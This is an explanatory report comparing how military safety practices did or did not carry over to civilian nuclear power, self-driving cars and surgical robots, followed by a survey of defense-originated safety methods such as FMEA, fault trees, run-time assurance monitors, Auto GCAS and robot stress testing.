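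GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations, found that most investigators blamed faulty equipment, poor design and inadequate procedures as well as training. The NRC had known about many of these problems for some time but had not considered most of them important.

### Did the design cross over without the discipline?

Roughly speaking, utilities adopted the Navy's reactor without the discipline that made it safe, but this account needs several corrections.

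Hiring operators trained by the Navy was not enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. According to an NRC note, everyone in the control room at the time had trained and served on the Navy's nuclear ships, three of them for eight, five and four years. They had come through the program that Rickover held up as a model. Their employer made little use of this background and had not asked for permission to see their Navy records. They were now running a much larger and different reactor, with weaker instructions and no organization to tell them what had happened in Ohio.

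Commercial builders also changed the design. They rejected the fuel arrangement Rickover had used at Shippingport and chose a cheaper core that needed refueling more often. Rickover's rule that a plant should tolerate disturbances without quick action by its operators was a safety practice built into the hardware, and it had partly disappeared by the time the Babcock & Wilcox design reached utilities. The steam generators at Three Mile Island held so little water that they boiled dry within minutes, leaving the operators less time to think.

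The naval safety record is also less conclusive than it sounds. American commercial reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years by 1979. If commercial and naval reactors had been equally likely to have a serious accident in any year, the chance that a single accident would happen to a commercial one was

500 / (500 + 1,800) ≈ 22%

The shortcomings that investigators found at Three Mile Island make it likely that the Navy's reactors were safer than civilian ones, though one accident can't prove it. Military ownership didn't guarantee good practice, however. In 1961 an accident at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed three men, and Duncan attributes it to the lack of the engineering standards and clear responsibility that Rickover insisted on.

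Rickover did not believe that the discipline depended on military rank. In a letter to Carter in December 1979, he wrote that commercial plants could achieve it too if the utilities set up their own organization to enforce it. He had already urged utility executives to give one vice president full responsibility for nuclear plants and no other duties. Also in December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons among them. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), had thanked Rickover in June for his "interesting and helpful" account of operator training. The utility that owned Three Mile Island later sought Rickover's opinion as well, and he reviewed its competence to run the undamaged reactor in *An Assessment of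 the GPU Nuclear Corporation Organization and Senior Management*.

Some of the discipline also crossed over, but more than 20 years after the design and only because an accident had frightened the industry. The same manufacturers had served both markets. Westinghouse ran the Navy's main reactor laboratory while selling reactors to utilities, and Babcock & Wilcox made parts for naval reactors. They worked to a stricter standard for Rickover because he demanded it, inspected the work and could afford it.

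### The Pentagon's robot races

Self-driving cars owe more to a military competition than to a military design. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. To find people who could build them, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered prizes for vehicles that could finish a long course on their own. In March 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and a Stanford University team won $2 million. In November 2007 six vehicles finished the Urban Challenge, a race of about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base in California, and a Carnegie Mellon University team won.

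DARPA expected the vehicles to fail and arranged the races so that failures would hurt nobody. Every vehicle had stop buttons on the outside and a radio receiver that let officials pause it or shut it off. In the desert, officials carrying the transmitter followed each robot in a chase vehicle. Teams had to pass trials on a closed track before DARPA let them start, and the public stayed well away from the course. The robots did meet human drivers in the Urban Challenge, but these were professionals in reinforced cars. Officials removed a 12-ton truck from that race when it nearly drove into a building. Two university teams' cars also collided at low speed, with nobody inside.

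This approach combined a high tolerance for failure with a very low tolerance for injury. The official with the transmitter, like Rickover's representative at Shippingport, could stop the machine and had no stake in keeping it running.

The races showed that a computer could drive, but provided almost no evidence of how safely. The six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge drove about 360 miles in total. About 1.1 people die in US traffic per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to travel about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse.

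### From the races to Uber

The people who built the winning vehicles soon went to work for companies. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's technical leader, joined him there. Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races, also worked at Google before cofounding a self-driving truck company. Uber, which had already hired dozens of people from Carnegie Mellon, bought the company in 2016, and Levandowski ran Uber's self-driving program until 2017.

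On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

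When the software finally recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent needless hard stops, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. Hard braking at that point could still have made a great difference. A car that travels at 43 mph (*v* = 19.2 meters per second) and brakes at *a* = 7 meters per second squared slows over a distance *d* to

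√(*v*² − 2*ad*)

With 23 meters left, that comes to about 6.8 meters per second, or 15 mph. The car actually hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

The operator was looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators, and failure to guard against the boredom of watching a machine that usually works, all of which it called consequences of an "inadequate safety culture." Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller had warned executives by email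 that the cars were being damaged every few days and that the company was not responding properly.

No published investigation appears to link these failings to the Pentagon's races or to military money. The NTSB blamed Uber's management, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Google's record also counts against the link. Its project drew its leaders from the same races, so its engineers should also have learned any recklessness the races taught. Yet the project kept two trained people in its early test cars and became Waymo, which reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have.

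DARPA's safety arrangements didn't carry over when its contestants moved to public roads. Some couldn't have, because a company can't close a city to traffic. But Uber could have kept the principle that someone whose only job is to watch the machine must be able to stop it in time. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Surgical robots

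The Pentagon paid for research on remote surgery because wounded soldiers often bleed to death before they reach a surgeon. SRI International, a California research institute, had been developing a system that let a surgeon at a console control instruments remotely. DARPA and the Army began funding it in the early 1990s. Richard Satava, an Army surgeon who managed the work at DARPA, imagined putting the robotic arms in an armored vehicle near the front while the surgeon worked from a field hospital miles away. Researchers tested the system on animals, but the Army never used it on wounded soldiers.

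One difficulty with remote surgery is delay. If an instrument moves at 3 centimeters per second and the surgeon sees it 0.3 seconds late, it has already traveled 9 millimeters before the surgeon can start to react, which is enough to go through the wall of an artery. Hospitals could avoid the problem by putting the console in the same room as the patient. They also had a different use for the robot, because its small jointed instruments could make keyhole surgery easier.

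Intuitive Surgical, founded in 1995, licensed SRI's technology and developed it into the da Vinci system, adding its own hardware and safety features suited to an operating room. For example, the instruments stop following the surgeon's hands when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer. The Army had never decided how reliable a surgical robot had to be, so there was no military safety standard for the company to inherit.

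A military standard might have been wrong for civilian surgery in any case. If a wounded soldier has a 60% chance of dying without an operation and a robot reduces that to 20%, the soldier should want the robot even if it breaks down in one operation in 20. A patient who needs a gallbladder removed should not accept anything close to that failure rate, because safe conventional surgery is available in the same hospital.

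Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the da Vinci for general keyhole surgery in July 2000, it compared 113 patients who had robotic operations for gallbladder disease or reflux with 132 who had the civilian alternative, conventional keyhole surgery. The results were similar, although the robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer. The FDA used its "510(k)" process, in which a maker shows that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. This process is less demanding than the full approval the FDA requires for the riskiest devices. The study was also too small to reveal rare harms. If a problem killed one patient in 1,000, there would be about an 89% chance that none of the 113 would die of it.

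Reports from hospitals later gave a fuller picture. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analyzed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA had received from 2000 to 2013, most of them about the da Vinci:

| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Malfunction without reported injury | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other | 1,028 | 9.7% |

The malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces that fell into patients, electrical sparks, and instruments that moved when they shouldn't have. From 2007 on, the combined rate of deaths and injuries stayed fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

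These figures may overstate or understate the harm robots cause. The robot did not necessarily cause a reported harm, since some patients would have died in any operation. But hospitals and manufacturers fail to report many events. In 2013 the FDA sent Intuitive a warning letter because the company had told customers how to avoid problems with certain instruments without properly informing the agency. Some harms wouldn't appear in such reports at all. A 2018 trial found that women with early cervical cancer were more likely to relapse after keyhole surgery than after open surgery. Most of those keyhole operations were not robotic, but the result led the FDA to warn in 2019 that nobody had established the safety of robots for treating cancer.

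Training was the weakest part of the system. The FDA clears the da Vinci surgical robot, but hospitals decide who may use it. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State performed his first unsupervised prostate operation with it, and the patient suffered serious complications. The patient's widow sued Intuitive, the manufacturer. In 2017 the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been told that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. A surgeon could start using this complex machine on patients after a few days of instruction and a few supervised cases, while Rickover's reactor operators needed a year of training before joining a crew.

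### Comparing the three

| | Nuclear power | Self-driving cars | Surgical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the military paid for | Working submarine reactors and much of the technology for Shippingport | Prizes, and grants to some teams | Research on remote surgery |
| Its safety practices | Long training, inspection, shared lessons, cautious design | Remote stop, chase vehicles, closed courses | Animal experiments; no standard for use on soldiers |
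| What reached civilians | The basic design and many operators at first; more of the discipline after 1979 | Engineers and their know-how | The basic technology |
| Who decided | The AEC, then utilities and the NRC | Companies, with little state oversight | Intuitive, the FDA and hospitals |

In each case, civilian managers and regulators chose which safety practices to keep. None of the investigations blamed a military tolerance for failure, and in nuclear power the military's standards were stricter than the civilian ones. The civilian problems came mainly from dropping useful military practices rather than adopting dangerous ones.

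However, three examples are too few to show how often this happens. If each technology had an even chance of going either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. These examples are also famous partly because they succeeded, and a military technology too dangerous for any civilian to adopt would not be among them. HEC Paris' *What Future Spillovers Will Defence Tech Create?* lists other candidates, including satellite navigation, the internet and jet engines, and choosing different examples could give a different answer.

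Today's robot makers may also have a freedom that Rickover's contractors lacked. According to an HEC Paris article, young companies with defense funding can skip certifications that civilian buyers would require, which lets them develop products very quickly. The article presents this as an advantage, and one of its two authors works for a group that promotes European defense technology. A company that builds its first robots for a customer who waives the tests may have no strict practices to bring to its civilian work.

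## Which civilian safety methods began in defense programs?

Several methods that engineers use to keep cars, airliners and robots safe began in US military programs or were developed with military money. The best documented are failure mode and effects analysis, system safety, run-time assurance and the stress testing of robot software. These methods are the strongest evidence that defense money can make civilian machines safer. But the armed forces paid for much of this work to protect costly weapons and the people operating them, so they have less reason to fund it for cheap drones that fly only once.

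### Listing the ways a part can fail

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail and work out what each failure would cause. They can then change the design before anyone gets hurt.

Sources disagree about where failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came from. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates it to 1949, when the US military issued a procedure for it. The safety assessment company exida credits the Minuteman nuclear missile program of the 1960s. Barsalou also found that Ford and Toyota were both using FMEA before 1977, the year Ford is sometimes said to have created it. The dates matter because carmakers without defense contracts use FMEA too, so comparing today's companies with and without such contracts would not show the military's influence.

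The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) pairs the list of failures with a way to rank them. Suppose a factory robot has an air-powered gripper that fails 50 times per million hours. If it runs for 4,000 hours a year, it will fail about 0.2 times a year. Engineers can multiply that figure by the share of failures of each kind and by the chance that such a failure injures someone:

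| How the gripper fails | Effect | Share of failures | Chance of injury | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure drops | Fingers open and the part falls | 50% | 2% | 0.002 |
| Valve sticks | Fingers stay closed and the robot stops | 30% | 0.1% | 0.00006 |
| Force sensor reads too low | Fingers squeeze too hard | 20% | 10% | 0.004 |

Failure of the force sensor is the least common failure but causes about two-thirds of the expected injuries, so the engineers should start there. They could add a valve that limits the air pressure whatever the sensor reads. To stop the gripper from dropping parts, they could fit a spring that closes the fingers when the air fails. They would then need to add a row to the table, because the spring could also keep a hand trapped.

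FMEA has weaknesses. Engineers usually consider one failure at a time, and they may overlook accidents in which nothing fails, such as a gripper closing as designed on the hand of a worker reaching for a part. In a reply to Barsalou's article, Richard Harpster, a critic of current FMEA handbooks, wrote that the Pentagon canceled its FMEA standard in 1998 because it was ineffective, and that some of the standard's flaws survive in civilian standards.

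### Looking at the whole system

Accidents destroyed several American missile silos in the early 1960s. Different contractors had built the missile, the fueling equipment and the silo, and each could do its job properly without noticing a danger created by combining the parts. The Air Force began requiring contractors to search for hazards across the whole weapon, starting during design. This approach, called system safety, led in 1969 to the first version of MIL-STD-882, the standard the Pentagon still uses to grade hazards.

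Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed a related method, the fault tree, in 1962 while studying how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. A fault tree works backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, whereas an FMEA works forward from a broken part to its possible effects.

For example, the gripper might crush a hand only if the force sensor and the pressure-limiting valve both fail. If each is faulty on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both will be faulty on only one day in a million. But if one power supply serves both and fails on one day in 10,000, it will cause about 100 times as many double failures. An engineer who considered the sensor and valve separately could easily miss this shared cause.

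Boeing, a Minuteman contractor, later used fault trees for its airliners, and the nuclear industry adopted them in the 1970s. ISO's standard for factory robots serves a similar purpose. It makes the installer responsible for the hazards of the whole installation, because a person can be trapped between an arm and a conveyor that are each safe on their own.

### A simple controller that watches a complex one

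Fault trees and FMEA work best when engineers can predict how each part will behave. They can't do that reliably for a neural network, so they may instead limit what the network can make the machine do. Run-time assurance is a simple, verified monitor that takes over from a complex controller when it is about to leave safe limits. For a drone, it works like this:

1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, chooses a command such as "fly forward at 10 meters per second."
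2. The monitor uses the drone's position and speed to predict whether it could still avoid a collision after obeying.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, a simple backup controller takes over and brakes.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the drone is well within its limits.

The monitor has to act while a maneuver can still save the drone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer stop in time. The safe limits must therefore depend on speed as well as position.

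Suppose a drone is flying toward a wall at *v* = 10 meters per second, can brake at *a* = 4 meters per second squared, and takes *t* = 0.2 seconds to begin braking. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 meters

The monitor must switch to the backup at least 14.5 meters from the wall. If it switched at 12.5 meters, the drone would hit the wall at 4 meters per second, or about 9 mph. A real monitor needs a larger margin. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the drone may travel another meter between checks. If a heavy load cuts the braking to 3 meters per second squared, the drone will hit the wall at 5 meters per second even if the monitor switches at 14.5 meters.

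The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they change the controller. That would help with Hegseth's plan to retrain drone AI overnight. A retrained network might fly badly, but as long as the monitor works and its assumptions hold, it would keep the drone from hitting the wall.

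The method has limits. Hobbs and colleagues want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller as well. A monitor protects only against hazards it can detect, so a drone whose sensor doesn't pick up glass could still hit a window. The machine also needs a safe backup action. A small drone can hover and a wheeled robot can stop, but a humanoid may fall if its motors freeze in the middle of a step.

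Abruptly switching control to a backup can also spoil a maneuver that would have ended safely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead blends the backup's commands with those of the pilot or AI. The pilot or AI has full control in the middle of the safe region, and control shifts gradually to the backup near the edge. The researchers worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to fly the system on a modified F-16 in 14 test scenarios over five flights. It kept the jet within its altitude, area and g-force limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human was flying in these tests, so they don't show how well the system would work with an AI pilot that fails in ways a human wouldn't.

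### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

In May 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered an F-16 over Arizona after its student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The software then rolled it upright and climbed away less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance in which the human pilot is the complex controller.

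Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it levels the wings and pulls up. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists its three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking control during low-level flying.

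The system has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed helped develop the system, but *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same figures. Both sources may leave out more recent rescues. The Air Force Safety Center also credits the system with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed counts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded a warning and the pilot recovered without further help.

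Even the F-16 total is an estimate, because some of the pilots might have woken in time. But it is unusually good evidence that a safety method works, because investigators could study the recorded flight after each rescue. In earlier tests, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 attempts under similar conditions.

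The Air Force was slow to use the system. Research began in the 1980s, and Shapiro reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because of a faulty analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it couldn't show how often pilots flew into the ground. He collected the missing figures and calculated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force began installing the system in its F-16 fleet in 2014.

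The Navy took even longer. It lost several F/A-18s in accidents between 2010 and 2016, and Congress used the fiscal 2019 defense act to call for safety improvements. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that this request went largely unanswered for years and that the Navy acknowledged the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes. In October 2024, two more aviators died when their EA-18G hit terrain near Mount Rainier.

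The Navy and Marine Corps have now tested a similar system on older Hornets, with 177 test points over 64 flights. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the fleet would start receiving it in 2026. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy's newer jets will get one too. A military buyer may therefore leave a proven safety system uninstalled for a decade, even when there is a crew aboard and the jet is worth tens of millions of dollars.

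Such technology can also come about without defense money. The FAA has required ground-proximity warnings on large airliners since the 1970s. Those systems alert the crew but leave the recovery to them, which usually makes sense in an aircraft with two conscious pilots.

### From the F-16 to a civil standard

NASA helped bring the idea to civilian aircraft. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* traces how researchers restructured the F-16 software from 2012 to 2017 to work on many kinds of vehicle, including small drones. The researchers also worked with the FAA, whose reaction Hook and Skoog recall as "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy." A working group then turned the approach into a standard, ASTM F3269, which came out in October 2017.

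According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, the standard also draws on the "Simplex" design of the 1990s, which came from a Pentagon-funded software institute at Carnegie Mellon, and on later studies at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Their group included an FAA software specialist and engineers from Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, so civilian experts shaped the standard too.

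ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) was meant to help applicants show a civil aviation authority that a drone's behavior stays within limits. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft more generally and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe.

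Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. The maker must also show that the monitor can detect trouble, and the backup can deal with it, everywhere the machine will operate. If the drone in the earlier example had a sensor range of only 10 meters, its maker would have to fit a better sensor or limit the drone to about 8.2 meters per second, the fastest speed from which it could stop within that distance.

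This is one of the clearest cases of a military safety practice reaching civilian robots. The same design appears in both places, and Skoog worked on both the fighter research and its civilian adaptation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds on the idea to check whether a high-level command would leave a car able to finish its trip without entering a restricted area. A company that follows the ASTM standard still needs a civil authority to accept its evidence before it gets approval to fly.

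### Feeding robots bad data

A Pentagon program for testing research paid Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center to look for hidden faults in robot software, in a project called Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Systems (ASTAA). Koopman and Wagner (2016) explain in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the testers kept a dictionary of normal and exceptional values for each type of data. They sent the software random combinations of these values while a separate monitor checked whether the robot did anything unsafe.

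NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* says that testers don't need the program's source code because they test the software through the connections it normally uses to receive data. A buyer can therefore test a robot without asking the maker to reveal trade secrets.

Over five years, a military-funded team tested 17 robots, autonomy systems and software libraries and found hundreds of bugs. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte et al., 2018) analyzes more than 150 of them. The systems came from companies and universities, so some civilian developers learned about their own systems' faults directly from this work.

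One common problem was the special value "not a number," which a computer produces when, for example, it divides zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater or less than something is false. Suppose a robot has the rule "if speed is greater than the limit, brake." If a faulty sensor makes the speed "not a number," the robot doesn't brake. A programmer can fix this by letting the robot keep moving only if its speed is at or below the limit. The two rules behave identically with ordinary numbers, so a thousand hours of normal driving might never reveal the difference.

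Stress testing finds crashes and violated limits, but it can't show that a robot is safe. A robot that handles every unusual numerical input correctly may still fail to recognize a person.

Two members of the team, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, also founded a company that helped the safety organization UL develop UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Koopman led the drafting, and UL published it in 2020. A company that follows it must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard lists many hazards to consider and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate.

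The stress tests are linked to UL 4600 mainly through these people and what they had learned about how robot software fails. Koopman had also studied faults in ordinary car software, so military funding deserves only part of the credit. UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States, and in some states a company can put robotaxis on the road without following it.

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA has also paid for work on machines that learn. DARPA (2020) called machine learning "inherently unpredictable," and its *Assured Autonomy* notes that older safety methods assume a system stops changing once it is in service. The program aimed to develop ways to keep checking the safety of a system that continues to learn.

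One of the program's test cases was an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centerline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used software to generate many runway scenarios in a flight simulator and search for ones in which the network failed. They sorted the failures into types, ran further tests to confirm the causes, and used the results to retrain the network. The retraining eliminated several types of failure and improved overall performance.

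Darren Cofer and colleagues tried run-time assurance on the same taxiing system. In a demonstration, they simulated a defect in the learned component, and a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. They later flight-tested a neural network for collision avoidance with the same kind of protection, a test cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

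Retraining removes known failures, while a monitor can limit the harm from failures nobody has found. Neither fully solves DARPA's problem, because a simulator reveals only the failures it can reproduce and a monitor needs trustworthy sensors. The program has mostly produced demonstrations and published tools, and no airliner appears to be taxiing passengers with a neural network as a result.

### Would anyone pay to protect an expendable drone?

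Most of these methods came from programs in which an accident could cause severe losses. An accidental missile launch could have killed millions of people, and an F-16 crash could kill a pilot who was expensive to train. A Marine test commander gave a similar reason for protecting older Hornets: "Every Hornet saved means one more aircraft and aviator available for combat."

The funding was also long-term. Auto GCAS took about 30 years from the first research to regular use, and Carnegie Mellon's testers had five years to collect bugs. The researchers could publish much of what they learned, too. A method is easier to publish than an accident report because it doesn't reveal which weapon has a weakness.

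The financial case is weaker for a $500 attack drone. If a collision monitor let 2% more of them reach their targets, it would be worth about $10 per drone. If the monitor needs an extra $30 sensor, the army will do better to buy more drones without it. If the monitor is only software and costs $5 million to develop, it will pay for itself after 500,000 drones. Ukraine uses far more than that in a year, but they are spread over many designs, so few makers could recover the cost alone. A government could solve this by paying for one monitor and giving it to every maker. The calculation also leaves out the safety of people on the ground, which could justify the $30 sensor even on a $500 drone.

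Militaries still have selfish reasons to pay for safety in other machines. Shield AI's uncrewed X-BAT jet will be expensive and is meant to fly near crewed jets, so its buyers should want something like Auto GCAS. Soldiers work beside ground robots and handle drones that carry explosives. They also train with drones near their own bases, where a runaway drone could hit a colleague.

The newest defense-funded work fits this pattern. The F-16 tests published in 2026 and the Navy's collision-avoidance program both involve crewed jets. The Air Force's call for technology to make humanoid falls safer is the most relevant to civilian robots, but it also concerns an expensive machine that works among the Air Force's own staff. The Pentagon has cut the office that oversees its weapons tests, but the laboratories that fund these methods have separate budgets and could continue funding them. They are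 less likely to develop safety methods for the cheapest drones unless someone counts the people those drones might hit.
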